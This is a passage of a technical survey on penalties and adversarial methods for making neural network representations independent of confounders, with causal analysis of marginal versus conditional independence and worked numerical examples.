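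*Nyström M-Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2023) describes HSIC as an MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent. For two groups with shares p and 1 − p, and a kernel for C that is 1 within a group and 0 between groups, HSIC equals 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD². The two penalties then differ only by a constant factor, which can be offset by adjusting lambda. But this factor is 0.125 for equal groups and 0.0045 when one group has 5% of the cases, so the same lambda can give a strong penalty in one dataset and a negligible one in another.

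A continuous confounder such as age has to be divided into bins before MMD can be applied, and the penalty ignores differences within a bin. Each batch also needs enough cases from every group, but a group with 5% of the data contributes only two or three cases to a batch of 50.

The MMD penalty that Müller and Berens tested compared the two halves of H instead of comparing groups of patients. This penalty is zero even when one half is an exact copy of the other, so it does not measure dependence between them. Its weak results in their benchmark are therefore not evidence against using MMD to compare groups.

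### Mutual information estimated by a network

Sejdinovic and colleagues also define MMD as the largest difference between the two groups' averages that any function in a certain class can produce. The kernel determines the class and allows the largest difference to be computed without searching over functions. A neural network covers a richer class, but requires that search.

*MINE* (2018) uses such a search to estimate mutual information, which is zero only under independence. It trains a network T that takes a value of H and a value of C and outputs one number. For any T,

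mutual information ≥ E[T(H, C)] − log E[exp(T(H, C*))]

where C* is the confounder value of an unrelated case. In practice C* comes from shuffling the cases within the batch, as *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes. T learns to give high values to real pairs and low values to shuffled ones. The encoder, the part of the main network that computes H, learns to bring the estimate down.

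If the three values of C in the three-patient example are equally common, the best T assigns log 3 to the real pair for the middle patient, log 1.5 to the other two real pairs, and a very large negative number to pairs that never occur. The first term is then 0.64 and the second is log 1 = 0, so the bound equals the true mutual information, 0.64 nats. If T assigns the same number to every pair, the bound is 0, whatever H contains.

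So an estimate of zero guarantees independence only if T is the best possible function. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022) explains that finding this function exactly is intractable, so the method approximates it by gradient ascent over batches. The penalty therefore lowers an underestimate of the dependence. The second term is also noisy in small batches, because it averages exponentials and a few shuffled pairs with high values of T can dominate the average.

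MINE does not need all n² pairs, but T must also be trained. Müller and Berens updated T on many additional batches after each encoder update. Training took 52 minutes on the chest X-rays, compared with 14 with distance correlation, and 501 minutes on a set of handwritten digits, compared with 6.

### Adversarial training and gradient reversal

Adversarial training uses a second network, the adversary, that simply predicts C from H. Each round has three steps:

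1. Update the encoder and the label predictor to lower the prediction loss.
2. Hold the encoder fixed and train the adversary to predict C from H.
3. Hold the adversary fixed and change the encoder so that the adversary's predictions get worse.

Gradient reversal combines these steps in a single pass. A layer between the encoder and the adversary passes H forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −lambda on the way back. The gradient that improves the adversary therefore also updates the encoder to make the adversary perform worse.

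In its third step, *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) uses a confusion loss, which is lowest when the adversary gives every scanner the same probability. Maximising the adversary's own loss instead could leave scanner information in H. If there are two scanners and the adversary predicts the wrong one for every image, its loss is very high, but H still determines the scanner, because swapping the predictions gives the right answers.

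They predicted age from brain scans of three studies, with 5,508, 813 and 452 training scans, and put at least one scan from each study into every batch of 32. Before removing anything, they trained the adversary until it could identify the scanner. Otherwise, its later failure would not be evidence that the scanner information had been removed. The second and third steps do not use age labels, so they can include scans of people whose age is unknown.

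*xDEEP-MSI*, which detects a genetic feature of bowel tumours in microscope images, uses a separate adversary for each confounder and applies them in turn. Separate adversaries can overlook dependence on a combination of confounders, such as a pattern found only in women scanned at one hospital. *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset* (Leming and Im, 2025) removed sex, age, site and type of scan from a model trained on 183,018 hospital images. It trained the encoder to make every image's representation resemble the most common kind, so that a CT scan's representation, for instance, would look like an MRI scan's.

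The model performed much worse on CT and PET images than on MRI. Leming and Im suspect that adversarial training caused this, because having a CT or PET scan was a sign of disease and the model could not separate scan type from disease. They compared the full model with one that used only metadata such as age and scan type, which measures what the images add but doesn't isolate the effect of the adversary.

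### The correlation adversary

For a continuous confounder, the obvious approach is to train the adversary to minimise squared error and the encoder to maximise it. Adeli and colleagues objected that this error has no upper limit and that the encoder can raise it without removing any information about the confounder. For example, if the confounder is age and the adversary's predictions all rise by 100 years, the error becomes huge, but the predictions are as strongly correlated with age as before.

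Their adversary instead maximises the squared correlation between C and its prediction of C, and the encoder minimises it. The objective for the encoder is

prediction loss + lambda × corr²(C, adversary's prediction)

with one such term for each confounder. The correlation lies between 0 and 1 after squaring, so neither side can push it off to infinity. By their theorem from the first section, driving this correlation to zero makes C mean-independent of H, provided that the adversary can represent any function of H.

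Even a perfect adversary of this kind would miss the dependence in the three-patient example, because the mean of C is already the same at every value of H. The distance correlation is still clearly above zero, and an adversary that treats the three values of C as categories would detect the dependence.

Adeli and colleagues first tested the method on 1,024 artificial images of blobs, in an early version of the experiment that Lu and colleagues later used. Accuracy on the training images was about 95% with ordinary training and about 90% with the correlation adversary. The ranges they give imply a ceiling of 83.3% for a model that ignores the confounder, not the 90% they assumed, so their model had either memorised some images or still used the confounder. The steep drop in squared distance correlation between features and confounder during training is better evidence of removal. With a squared-error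 adversary, this correlation was unstable.

In the second experiment, they diagnosed HIV from the brain scans of 122 patients and 223 controls, with age as the confounder. They trained the adversary on the controls only, for reasons related to the choice between marginal and conditional independence.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Squared distance correlation with age |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.6% | 0.21 |
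| Network also trained to predict age | 74.2% | 0.47 |
| Squared-error adversary | 64.8% | 0.22 |
| Penalty on the correlation between output and age | 73.2% | 0.15 |
| Correlation adversary | 74.2% | 0.05 |

The drop in dependence is large, and it was measured without the adversary. The 2.6-point gain in accuracy is less convincing, because it is about the standard error of a single accuracy figure in a sample of this size. The network trained to predict age also gained just as much, even though it stored much more of the confounder.

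In the third experiment, networks classified 1,253 photographs of members of parliament as male or female, with skin shade on a six-point scale as the confounder. With VGG16, a standard network, the method raised accuracy from 94.1% to 96.3% and lowered the squared distance correlation from 0.17 to 0.12. With ResNet50, another standard network, it raised accuracy from 90.7% to 94.1% and lowered the correlation from 0.29 to 0.23. Again, a ResNet50 that was also trained to predict skin shade was about as accurate, at 94.0%. The method narrowed the average gap in true positive rates between shades from 4.3 to 2.0 points with VGG16 and from 11.2 to 2.9 with ResNet50, but most of the measured dependence on skin shade remained.

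### Unstable training and weak adversaries

Adversarial training looks for a saddle point, where the encoder cannot lower the objective and the adversary cannot raise it, instead of minimising one loss as ordinary training does. Gradient steps are not guaranteed to reach it. For example, let x be the amount of confounder in H, which can be positive or negative, and let y be the adversary's weight on it. The encoder minimises xy and the adversary maximises it, so the solution is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η simultaneously, x becomes x − ηy and y becomes y + ηx, so x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² each time. With η = 0.1, the distance from the solution grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If they take turns with small steps, x and y circle the solution without reaching it.

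In real networks, other forces such as the prediction loss can damp this circling, but Kasieczka and Shih report that adversarial training still needs careful tuning of learning rates, batch sizes and training length. They also report that the encoder's total loss has no lower limit, so training can diverge to a meaningless result. Using the squared correlation prevents this divergence but not the circling.

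Training can be stable and still leave traces of the confounder, because the encoder only has to remove what its adversary can detect. In the two-scanner example used for MMD, a linear adversary trained with cross-entropy does no better than a constant guess, although a network with one hidden layer could identify the scanner in every case. An adversary that learns too slowly also misses information that remains. *Metadata-guided feature disentanglement for functional genomics*, which uses a correlation adversary to separate biological from technical features, acknowledges that the capacity of the predicting networks limits the independence it achieves.

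Akash and colleagues similarly point out that when a penalty without an adversary is approximated, as it must be in practice, a modest adversary can often still recover the confounder. Low accuracy of the training adversary is therefore weak evidence that the confounder has been removed, and a new probe trained on the finished representation is a better check.

### Which measure suits which confounder

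The choice of penalty depends first on the type of confounder. If several confounders enter distance correlation as one vector, they need a common scale. With age in years and sex coded as 0 and 1, for example, the distances depend almost entirely on age. Batch size matters less for an adversary with cross-entropy, because its weights retain what it learned from earlier batches. The batch sizes below are rough judgements based on the formulas and experiments above.

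| Measure | Binary confounder | Continuous confounder | Many confounders | Batch size | Settings besides lambda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation | Yes | Yes | One vector, on a common scale | Hundreds or more | None |
| HSIC | Yes | Yes | One vector, or a product of kernels | Hundreds or more | Kernels and their widths |
| MMD | Yes | Only in bins | One group per combination | Dozens of cases per group | Kernel, width, bins |
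| MINE | Yes | Yes | One vector | Large, with extra updates of T | Size of T, learning rate, updates per round |
| Adversary with cross-entropy | Yes | Only in bins | One output or adversary each | Can be small (32 in Dinsdale and colleagues) | Adversary's size, learning rate, update schedule |
| Correlation adversary | Yes | Yes, for the expected value only | One output each | Enough for a steady correlation | Adversary's size, learning rate, update schedule |

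## Should independence hold across all cases or only among cases with the same label?

Any of these measures can compare H with C across all training cases or separately within each label. Comparing across all cases aims for marginal independence, where H has the same distribution at every value of C. Comparing within labels aims for conditional independence, where the distribution is the same at every value of C among cases that share a label. With MMD and two scanners, the marginal penalty compares the scanners once, using all patients. The conditional penalty compares them separately among patients with and without the disease, then adds the two results.

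The two goals conflict when C and Y are associated. Suppose that both have two values and that H is conditionally independent of C. Then for any event involving H, such as H > 0,

P(H > 0 | C = 1) − P(H > 0 | C = 0) = [P(Y = 1 | C = 1) − P(Y = 1 | C = 0)] × [P(H > 0 | Y = 1) − P(H > 0 | Y = 0)]

The left side is zero for every such event only if H is also marginally independent of C. If C and Y are associated, this requires the last bracket to be zero for every event, so H contains no information about the label. In the chest X-rays of Müller and Berens, about 95% of the men and 5% of the women had an effusion, so the first bracket on the right is about 0.9. A perfect effusion detector that ignored sex would have a flag rate about 90 percentage points higher for men than for women. A marginal penalty would be large for this detector, while a conditional penalty would be zero.

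The conditional penalty is nevertheless the wrong one for some data.

### The direction of cause and effect

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, aim for a predictor whose output for each case would be the same if C had been different and all else equal. They call this counterfactual invariance. Such a predictor can use only the part of the input that C does not affect, here called W. The penalty should therefore enforce the independence condition that W satisfies, which depends on how the data arise.

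They consider two causal graphs. C influences the input X in both, and C and Y are associated.

- The label causes the input (C → X ← Y). A reviewer's opinion of a film, recorded as a star rating Y, shapes the text X of the review. The film's genre C also affects the text.
- The input causes the label (C → X → Y). Readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, so the text X influences the number of votes Y. The confounder C is the review's sentiment.

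Their Theorem 3.2 lists what must be true of a counterfactually invariant predictor f:

1. If the label causes the input, f(X) is independent of C given Y.
2. If the input causes the label, and C and Y may share a common cause but did not influence which cases entered the data, f(X) is independent of C over all cases.
3. If the input causes the label, and C and Y are linked by selection without a common cause, f(X) is independent of C given Y. This requires the association to be "purely spurious", meaning that W and C together contain all the information that X has about Y.

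The proof is based on the paths between W and C. When the label causes the input, W is related to C only through Y, so W and C are independent among cases with the same label.

When the input causes the label and an unmeasured variable U causes both C and Y, the path is W → Y ← U → C. Y is a collider on this path, so W and C are independent across all cases but become dependent among cases with the same Y. Suppose that book buyers write more positive reviews and also vote more generously. Among reviews with the same number of votes, the badly written ones are then more likely to be about books, and so more likely to be positive. A model that judged only writing quality would therefore violate conditional independence, and the conditional penalty would push it towards using sentiment.

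With selection, the path is W → Y → S ← C, where S is inclusion in the data. Selection opens this path, and holding Y fixed closes it. But holding Y fixed could also open a path through any part of the input that C affects and that influences Y. The "purely spurious" condition rules this out.

Fairness researchers, for whom C is a trait such as race or sex, call marginal independence of the prediction from C "demographic parity" and conditional independence given the label "equalised odds" or "separation".

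### Other ways the data can arise

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, extend this analysis to several confounders at once. They add the case where the label causes the confounder, which also calls for conditional independence. They prove that no single independence condition is right for every type of link. They also consider environments that differ in the true signal, such as hospitals with different kinds of patients, where independence holds only within each environment.

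*Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (Anthis and Veitch, 2023) adds two more situations. In the first, the confounder C distorts how the label Y is recorded, as when police are more likely to report crimes by one group although the groups commit equally many. An invariant predictor is then independent of C across all cases. In the second, C and the input together determine which cases enter the data, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances. An invariant predictor then generally depends on C both across all cases and among cases with the same label, so neither penalty is right. Instead, Y is independent of C given the prediction, a condition called calibration.

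| How the data arise | What holds for an invariant predictor |
|---|---|
| Label causes input | Independence from C given Y |
| Input causes label; C and Y share a common cause | Independence from C over all cases |
| Input causes label; C and Y influence selection | Independence from C given Y, if the association is purely spurious |
| Input causes label; label causes C | Independence from C given Y |
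| C distorts the recorded label | Independence from C over all cases |
| C and the input influence selection | Calibration only |

Anthis and Veitch checked three of these cases on a standard income dataset with a simulated confounder. They built the invariant predictor without a penalty, by averaging an ordinary model's predictions with C set to 0 and to 1. When C distorted the recorded label, the overall gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions was less than 0.001, and the gap within labels was 0.09. When C and the label influenced selection, the overall gap was 0.13 and the gap within labels was 0.002. When C and the input influenced selection, the overall gap was 0.14 and the gap within labels was 0.08, but the calibration gap was 0.004.

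The type of link is hard to learn from the data. Kaur and colleagues show that data from several environments can identify it under special conditions, including that the true signal has the same distribution in every environment. Otherwise, someone who knows how the data were generated has to specify it. In medical imaging, the label usually causes the input, because the disease changes the image, and this favours the conditional penalty.

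### Independence does not guarantee invariance

The conditions in Theorem 3.2 are necessary but not sufficient for counterfactual invariance. One reason is that H can be independent of C across a distribution even if changing C would change H in individual cases. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, illustrate this with two binary variables, here called C and H. In each case, H can respond to C in one of four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to C, or the opposite of C. Suppose H equals C in half the cases and is the opposite of C in the other half. H is then 1 in half the cases at either value of C, so it is independent of C, yet changing C would change H in every case. If H is instead always 0 in half the cases and always 1 in the rest, the observable data are identical, but changing C would never change H.

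Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions bounds how often H would stay the same. They also show that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are those whose inputs C does not affect. If a scanner affects every pixel, the only exactly invariant model may therefore be one that gives every image the same output.

Veitch and colleagues also point out that H can be independent of C in the data even though C influences H. This can happen if the training data lack some values of C, such as a third scanner, or if the causal graph omits a common cause of C and the input.

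This gap matters most when a model must treat each individual the same regardless of their value of C, as in fairness applications. Average accuracy depends only on the joint distribution of H and Y.

### A worked example

Suppose Y and C each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in training is 0.6. The model receives two features, x1 = Y + noise and x2 = C. The noise has variance 1 and is independent of everything else. Since the label causes x1, the conditional penalty is the right one. The representation is a single number, H = a·x1 + b·x2, which is also the prediction of Y.

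Without a penalty, least squares gives a = 0.390 and b = 0.366. The model uses C because C helps make up for the noise in x1.

Among cases with the same Y, x1 varies only through its noise, so H can depend on C only through b. A strong conditional penalty therefore forces b to zero, and the best value of a is then 0.5.

A strong marginal penalty forces the covariance between H and C to zero. This covariance is 0.6a + b, since x1 contains Y and Y is correlated with C. So b must be −0.6a, and the best weights are a = 0.390 and b = −0.234.

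If the correlation between C and Y is r in the test data and nothing else changes, the mean squared error is

(1 − a)² + a² + b² − 2(1 − a)br

| Training | a | b | Error at r = 0.6 | Error at r = 0 | Error at r = −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.390 | 0.658 | 0.926 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Marginal penalty | 0.390 | −0.234 | 0.750 | 0.579 | 0.408 |

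The marginal penalty makes the model subtract C rather than ignore it, to cancel x1's correlation with C, which exists only because x1 measures Y. A higher C therefore lowers the prediction, even though high C went with high Y in training. The marginal penalty beats the conditional penalty only if the correlation between C and Y reverses after training, with r below about −0.28.

The error without a penalty is 0.658 − 0.446r, which is less than 0.5 when r is above about 0.35. So if the correlation only weakens from 0.6 to 0.4, unpenalised training is still the best of the three.

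A weaker marginal penalty can work quite well here. With a penalty of lambda times the squared covariance of H and C, a stays at 0.390 for every lambda, while b falls from 0.366 towards −0.234 as lambda grows. b reaches zero at a lambda of about 1.6, where the error is 0.524 at every r, almost as low as with the conditional penalty. At larger values of lambda, b is negative and the model subtracts C.

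The two penalties switch roles when the input causes the label. Let Y = x1 + U + noise, where the three terms are independent with variance 1, and let the second feature again be C, which equals U in training. The marginal penalty gives H = x1, and its error is 2 for any correlation r between C and U in the test data. The conditional penalty gives H = 1.2·x1 + 0.6·C, which keeps much of the confounder. Its error is 1.2 in training, 2.4 when r is 0 and 3.6 when r is −1. Without a penalty, H = x1 + C, and the errors in the same three cases are 1, 3 and 5.

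### Experiments with matched and mismatched penalties

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on text by fine-tuning the language model BERT with an MMD penalty on its output probabilities. They used batches of 1,024 texts and values of lambda up to 128.

Their first dataset contained Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery. The label was whether the rating was positive, so the label caused the text. They added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the", and made the suffix agree with the label in 30% of the reviews. They then swapped the suffixes in the test reviews and counted how often the predicted label changed. The share of predictions that changed fell to 1.4% with the conditional penalty and, at best, 2.8% with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also made predictions stable, but much less accurate on familiar data.

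In a more natural test, the confounder was sentiment, measured by star rating. One task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing", where the product causes the text. Veitch and colleagues created the association between sentiment and the label by setting different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews in the first task and by selecting reviews in the second. To test invariance, they swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews.

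In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to these exchanges. The marginal penalty made them more sensitive in the clothing task. Matched penalties also gave the best accuracy when the association with sentiment changed, but somewhat lower accuracy on familiar data. The unpenalised model for helpfulness did worse than chance when the association was strongly reversed.

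MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, has a confounder that the researchers did not create: negation words such as "not". Each pair is labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the label caused the text. They often used negation to write contradictions. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst combination of label and negation, with only a small loss in overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve on unpenalised training. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so its accuracy in the worst combination was zero.

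Kaur and colleagues compared penalties on small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. They made the lighting depend on the category, with a correlation of 0.90 in one training environment and 0.95 in another. In the test data, lighting and category were unrelated. The environments also contained different toys, so, by their analysis, H should be independent of lighting among photographs that share both a category and an environment.

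| Where the penalty compared lighting conditions | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 65.5% |
| Across all photographs | 72.7% |
| Within environments | 76.2% |
| Within categories | 79.7% |
| Within categories and environments | 85.4% |

All four penalties beat unpenalised training, but Kaur and colleagues had tuned each one on validation data that resembled the test data. They then compared the correct penalty with the within-environment one, which ignores the category, at lambda values of 1, 10 and 100. As lambda rose, accuracy with the wrong penalty dropped below 40%, while accuracy with the correct one hardly changed. The worked example suggests that this happens because a weak marginal penalty mostly reduces the model's reliance on the confounder, while a strong one also forces the model to remove or cancel information about the label. A wrong penalty that improves accuracy at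 one lambda can therefore greatly reduce it at another.

In another version of the experiment, the camera angle varied between environments independently of the category. Accuracy was 69.6% when the lighting was correctly treated as dependent on the category and the angle as independent of it, and 65.1% when these roles were swapped. In a separate test on artificial data, the conditional penalty did better when the label caused the confounder or selection linked the two, and the marginal penalty did better when they had a common cause.

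### Training the adversary on one label

The confounder-free network of Zhao and colleagues applies the conditional approach to adversarial training. The encoder and label predictor learn from all cases, but the correlation adversary, taken from Adeli and colleagues, trains only on cases with one label, as it did in their HIV experiment. The encoder's updates against the adversary also use only those cases.

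For HIV, the adversary learned to predict age from healthy controls only, so that training would not remove signs of disease that resemble ageing. This directly enforces independence from age only among controls, which is a weaker condition than independence within each label.

As in the version by Adeli and colleagues, balanced accuracy across all participants rose by only about 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. It rose more among 122 patients and 122 controls of similar age, from 68.4% to 74.2%. The ordinary network detected only 36.3% of the younger patients in this group, while the confounder-free network detected 62.7%. Zhao and colleagues also trained a new probe to predict age from each network's finished representation. Among controls, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.95 for the ordinary network and 0.12 for the confounder-free network.

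Their second experiment predicted sex from the brain scans of 334 boys and 340 girls aged 12 to 21. The confounder was a pubertal development score, which was higher on average in girls. The table shows balanced accuracy for different ways of training the adversary. The matched group contained 200 boys and 200 girls with the same distribution of pubertal scores.

| Adversary trained on | Everyone | Matched group | Early puberty | Later puberty |
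|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 90.3% | 87.3% | 79.5% | 90.6% |
| Both sexes together | 83.0% | 83.3% | 74.1% | 87.3% |
| Girls only | 85.2% | 84.3% | 78.2% | 89.0% |
| Boys only | 88.8% | 88.5% | 87.8% | 93.0% |

Training the adversary on both sexes together, which amounts to a marginal penalty, lowered accuracy in every column. Training it on boys improved accuracy slightly in the matched group and by 8.3 points in early puberty. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference between training on boys and training on girls to the range of scores. The boys' scores covered the full range, but few girls had low scores, so an adversary trained on girls had little data from the range where the ordinary network made most of its errors. However, either sex was suitable in theory, and they chose boys by comparing these results, so the 88.5% may be slightly optimistic.

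When the label is continuous, the adversary can't be trained only on cases that share a single label. Zhao and colleagues predicted bone age from 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, with sex as the confounder. They trained the adversary on a set resampled to have equal numbers of boys and girls in every ten-month interval from 75 to 175 months. The average error fell from 13.8 months to 11.2, whereas training the adversary on all children made little difference.

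Resampling so that Y and C are unrelated removes the conflict between the two kinds of independence, because it makes the first bracket on the right of the earlier equation zero. Conditional independence then implies marginal independence, but the converse is false. H could be higher for boys among younger children and for girls among older ones, and the differences could cancel.

### Continuous labels and confounders

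Resampling into intervals works poorly when the label has several dimensions or when few cases share similar values. A penalty that compares only cases with nearly the same label has the same problem in a small batch. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) introduces a measure that avoids this problem, CIRCE (conditional independence regression covariance).

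CIRCE builds on a theorem from 1980 by the statistician J. J. Daudin. H is conditionally independent of C given Y exactly when

E[g(H) × (h(C, Y) − E[h(C, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The second factor is what remains of h after a regression on Y. H needs no such regression, because the remainder averages zero at every value of Y. Subtracting from g(H) its own average given Y would therefore leave the expectation unchanged.

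In the worked example, the remainder of C after regression on Y is C − 0.6Y. Its covariance with H is 0.64b, which is zero only when b is zero, as the conditional penalty requires. CIRCE replaces this single covariance with a kernel measure that covers nonlinear functions as well:

1. Before training, regress kernel features of C on Y, using separate held-out data.
2. In each batch, compute for every pair of cases the similarity of their H values, the similarity of their labels, and the similarity of what remains of C after the regression.
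3. Multiply the three similarities for each pair, add up the products and divide by n(n − 1), where n is the batch size.
4. Add lambda times the result to the prediction loss.

With Gaussian kernels, the population value of CIRCE is zero only under conditional independence. Its regression does not involve H, so it doesn't have to be repeated as the network changes. HSCIC, an earlier kernel measure, needs three regressions, two of which involve H and must be repeated in every batch. But CIRCE's regression also limits its precision. Even under favourable conditions, the error from the regression shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of held-out cases, so halving that error takes 16 times as many cases.

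Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with HSCIC and with the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which correlates the residuals of H and C after regressing each on Y. In simple artificial problems with one-dimensional variables, all three made the predictions almost perfectly invariant, with practically the same loss of accuracy. With more dimensions, GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE for the same invariance, and HSCIC failed completely when the label had 20 dimensions.

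They also trained networks to predict the vertical position of a shape in an image, with its horizontal position as the confounder. When the two positions were linearly related in training, CIRCE and GCM both worked well on test images where the positions were unrelated. When the relation was nonlinear, CIRCE did best, HSCIC came second and GCM did poorly, because the remainder it used was uncorrelated with the horizontal position. On photographs of faces, with camera angle as the label and the direction of the light as the confounder, CIRCE did only slightly better than HSCIC.

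*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) develops CIRCE and a related measure into a statistical test, SplitKCI, which could be used to check a finished representation. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) shows how much such tests depend on the kernel for the variable held fixed, here the label. A wide kernel mixes cases with different labels and can hide dependence that exists only among cases with similar labels, while a narrow one leaves too few cases for a reliable estimate. A low value of CIRCE is therefore weak evidence of independence unless it stays low at several kernel widths.

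*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) instead penalises conditional mutual information, I(H; C | Y), the information that H and C share once the label is known. This quantity is defined for both categorical and continuous variables. If the variables in the worked example are Gaussian, it is 0.22 nats without a penalty, and H has 0.47 nats of information about the label. The marginal penalty reduces these to 0.10 and 0.14 nats, and the conditional penalty reduces them to zero and 0.35 nats. In this example, the marginal penalty therefore keeps less information about the label than the conditional one and leaves more dependence on the confounder among cases with the same label.

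## What can be done when the confounder was never measured?

Every penalty described so far needs the value of C for each training case, but often nobody recorded it. Three things can stand in for the missing variable: a prediction of C from another model, a common cause inferred from the inputs themselves, or a record of the environment (such as a hospital or a year) that each case came from. Each requires an assumption that cannot be confirmed from the inputs and labels alone.

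### Predicting the confounder with another model

In *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, Landeiro and Culotta (2017) used people's tweets to predict whether they lived in New York or Los Angeles. The confounder was gender, which they treated as unknown in the main data. They trained a gender classifier on other users and used its predictions instead of the true values.

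Their method is back-door adjustment, which needs no penalty. A logistic regression predicts location from the words and gender together. For a new user, it averages the predictions for both genders, weighted by each gender's share of the training data:

P(Y | X) = sum over c of P(Y | X, c) × P(c)

During training, the gender term accounts for the link between gender and location, so words that merely indicate gender get smaller weights.

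Errors in the predicted gender weaken the adjustment. Suppose half the users are women and the classifier gets a share p of each gender wrong, regardless of location. The predicted gender C′ then has a weaker correlation with the label than the true gender:

corr(Y, C′) = (1 − 2p) × corr(Y, C)

If 20% of the gender labels are wrong, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.48, an effect called attenuation. The model then gives too little weight to the gender term and too much to the words that indicate gender.

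Landeiro and Culotta replaced known genders with wrong ones to show how errors in the confounder weaken adjustment. They tested on data where gender and location were less strongly related than in training, and measured F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Adjusting for the true genders raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.85, but this gain shrank quickly as they added errors.

Replacing the confounder C with a noisy proxy C′ affects some of the earlier methods more than others. Suppose C′ = C + u, where the error u is independent of everything else. Then Cov(H, C′) = Cov(H, C), so a penalty that brings the covariance with C′ to zero also removes the covariance with C. The R² with C′ is smaller than the R² with C by the factor Var(C)/Var(C′), but a larger lambda can offset this. A layer that subtracts the regression on C′, such as metadata normalisation, uses a slope that is too small by the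 same factor. If the factor is 0.5, half the covariance with C remains.

However, when a model predicts C from X, its errors depend on X. H is also computed from X, so the errors are not independent of H, and zero covariance between H and C′ no longer guarantees zero covariance between H and C.

### Correcting for attenuation

Landeiro and Culotta's main correction, correlation matching, has three steps:

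1. Estimate the variance of the gender classifier's errors, V_e, by cross-validation on the data where gender is known.
2. Estimate the true correlation as r = r′ × √(1 + V_e/V_c), where r′ is the observed correlation and V_c is the variance of the predicted genders minus V_e.
3. Flip individual predicted genders until their correlation with location is close to r, while keeping the predictions as probable as possible under the gender classifier.

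In the example with 20% errors, V_e is 0.16 and V_c is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09, so the estimate is 0.48 × √(1 + 0.16/0.09) = 0.8, which is correct. The third step is less clear. Its stated purpose is to flip likely mistakes first, which would require starting with the classifier's least confident predictions, but the algorithm starts with the most confident ones.

They compared this with dropping the cases where the gender classifier was unsure. The table shows the standard deviation of the F1 for location across test sets with different correlations between gender and location. A lower value means that the model is less sensitive to changes in that correlation.

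| F1 of the gender classifier | No correction | Correlation matching | Dropping unsure cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.784 | 0.064 | 0.021 | 0.061 |
| 0.702 | 0.068 | 0.036 | 0.080 |
| 0.645 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 0.101 |
| 0.557 | 0.072 | 0.124 | 0.095 |

Correlation matching with the best gender classifier improved F1 for location by 10 to 15 points under the most extreme shifts, and its results came close to those of adjusting with the true genders. When the gender classifier's F1 was well below 0.65, correlation matching made the model more sensitive to the shift than it was without any correction.

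A second task was to predict whether each of 4,084 Twitter users smoked. When gender and smoking were related in the same way in training and testing, correlation matching and adjustment with the true genders both scored about 5 points below the unadjusted model.

The correction assumes that the gender classifier makes errors at the same rate in the main data as in its own training data, and that these errors are unrelated to the label. The second assumption is doubtful when both models use the same text. Measuring gender for even a few hundred cases in the main data makes it possible to check both assumptions.

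### Inferring a common cause from the inputs

When no data with known C exist, the inputs may still contain information about C, because a hidden variable that influences many inputs makes them correlated with one another. Wang and Blei (2018), in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes*, used this idea to estimate the effects of many causes at once, such as how individual actors affect a film's revenue. Their method, the deconfounder, fits a factor model, in which the observed variables are independent of one another once a few hidden variables are known. It then uses the inferred hidden variables as a substitute for the confounder.

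Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, built a related method for training representations, called CAUSAL-REP. Here the inputs are pixels or word counts, and C is whatever makes them vary together, such as the overall design of an image. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a factor model to the inputs without using the labels, and infer C for each case. Continue only if the inputs determine C almost exactly, a condition that Wang and Jordan call pinpointability.
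2. Train the representation to maximise the objective below.
3. Fit a new predictor of the label from H alone. C plays no further part, so new cases do not need it.

The objective is

sum over j of log PNS_j + lambda × [(1/d) × sum over j of log(1 − R²_j) − alpha × ‖W‖²]

where j runs over the d dimensions of H. PNS_j is a lower bound on the probability that feature j is both necessary and sufficient for the label, meaning that the label would be as observed with the feature's actual value and different with another value. The bound compares the label's probability in these two situations while holding C and the other dimensions fixed.

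R²_j is the share of the variance of dimension j that the inferred C explains. Training maximises the objective, so adding log(1 − R²_j) penalises high R². The term is 0 when R² is 0, −0.69 when R² is 0.5 and −4.6 when R² is 0.99. In a loss to be minimised, the term would be −log(1 − R²_j), which is about the same as the ordinary R² penalty when R² is small but grows without limit as R² approaches 1. If H and C are jointly Gaussian, −log(1 − R²_j) is twice the mutual information between dimension j and C.

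The last term, −alpha × ‖W‖², penalises large weights in the function that computes H.

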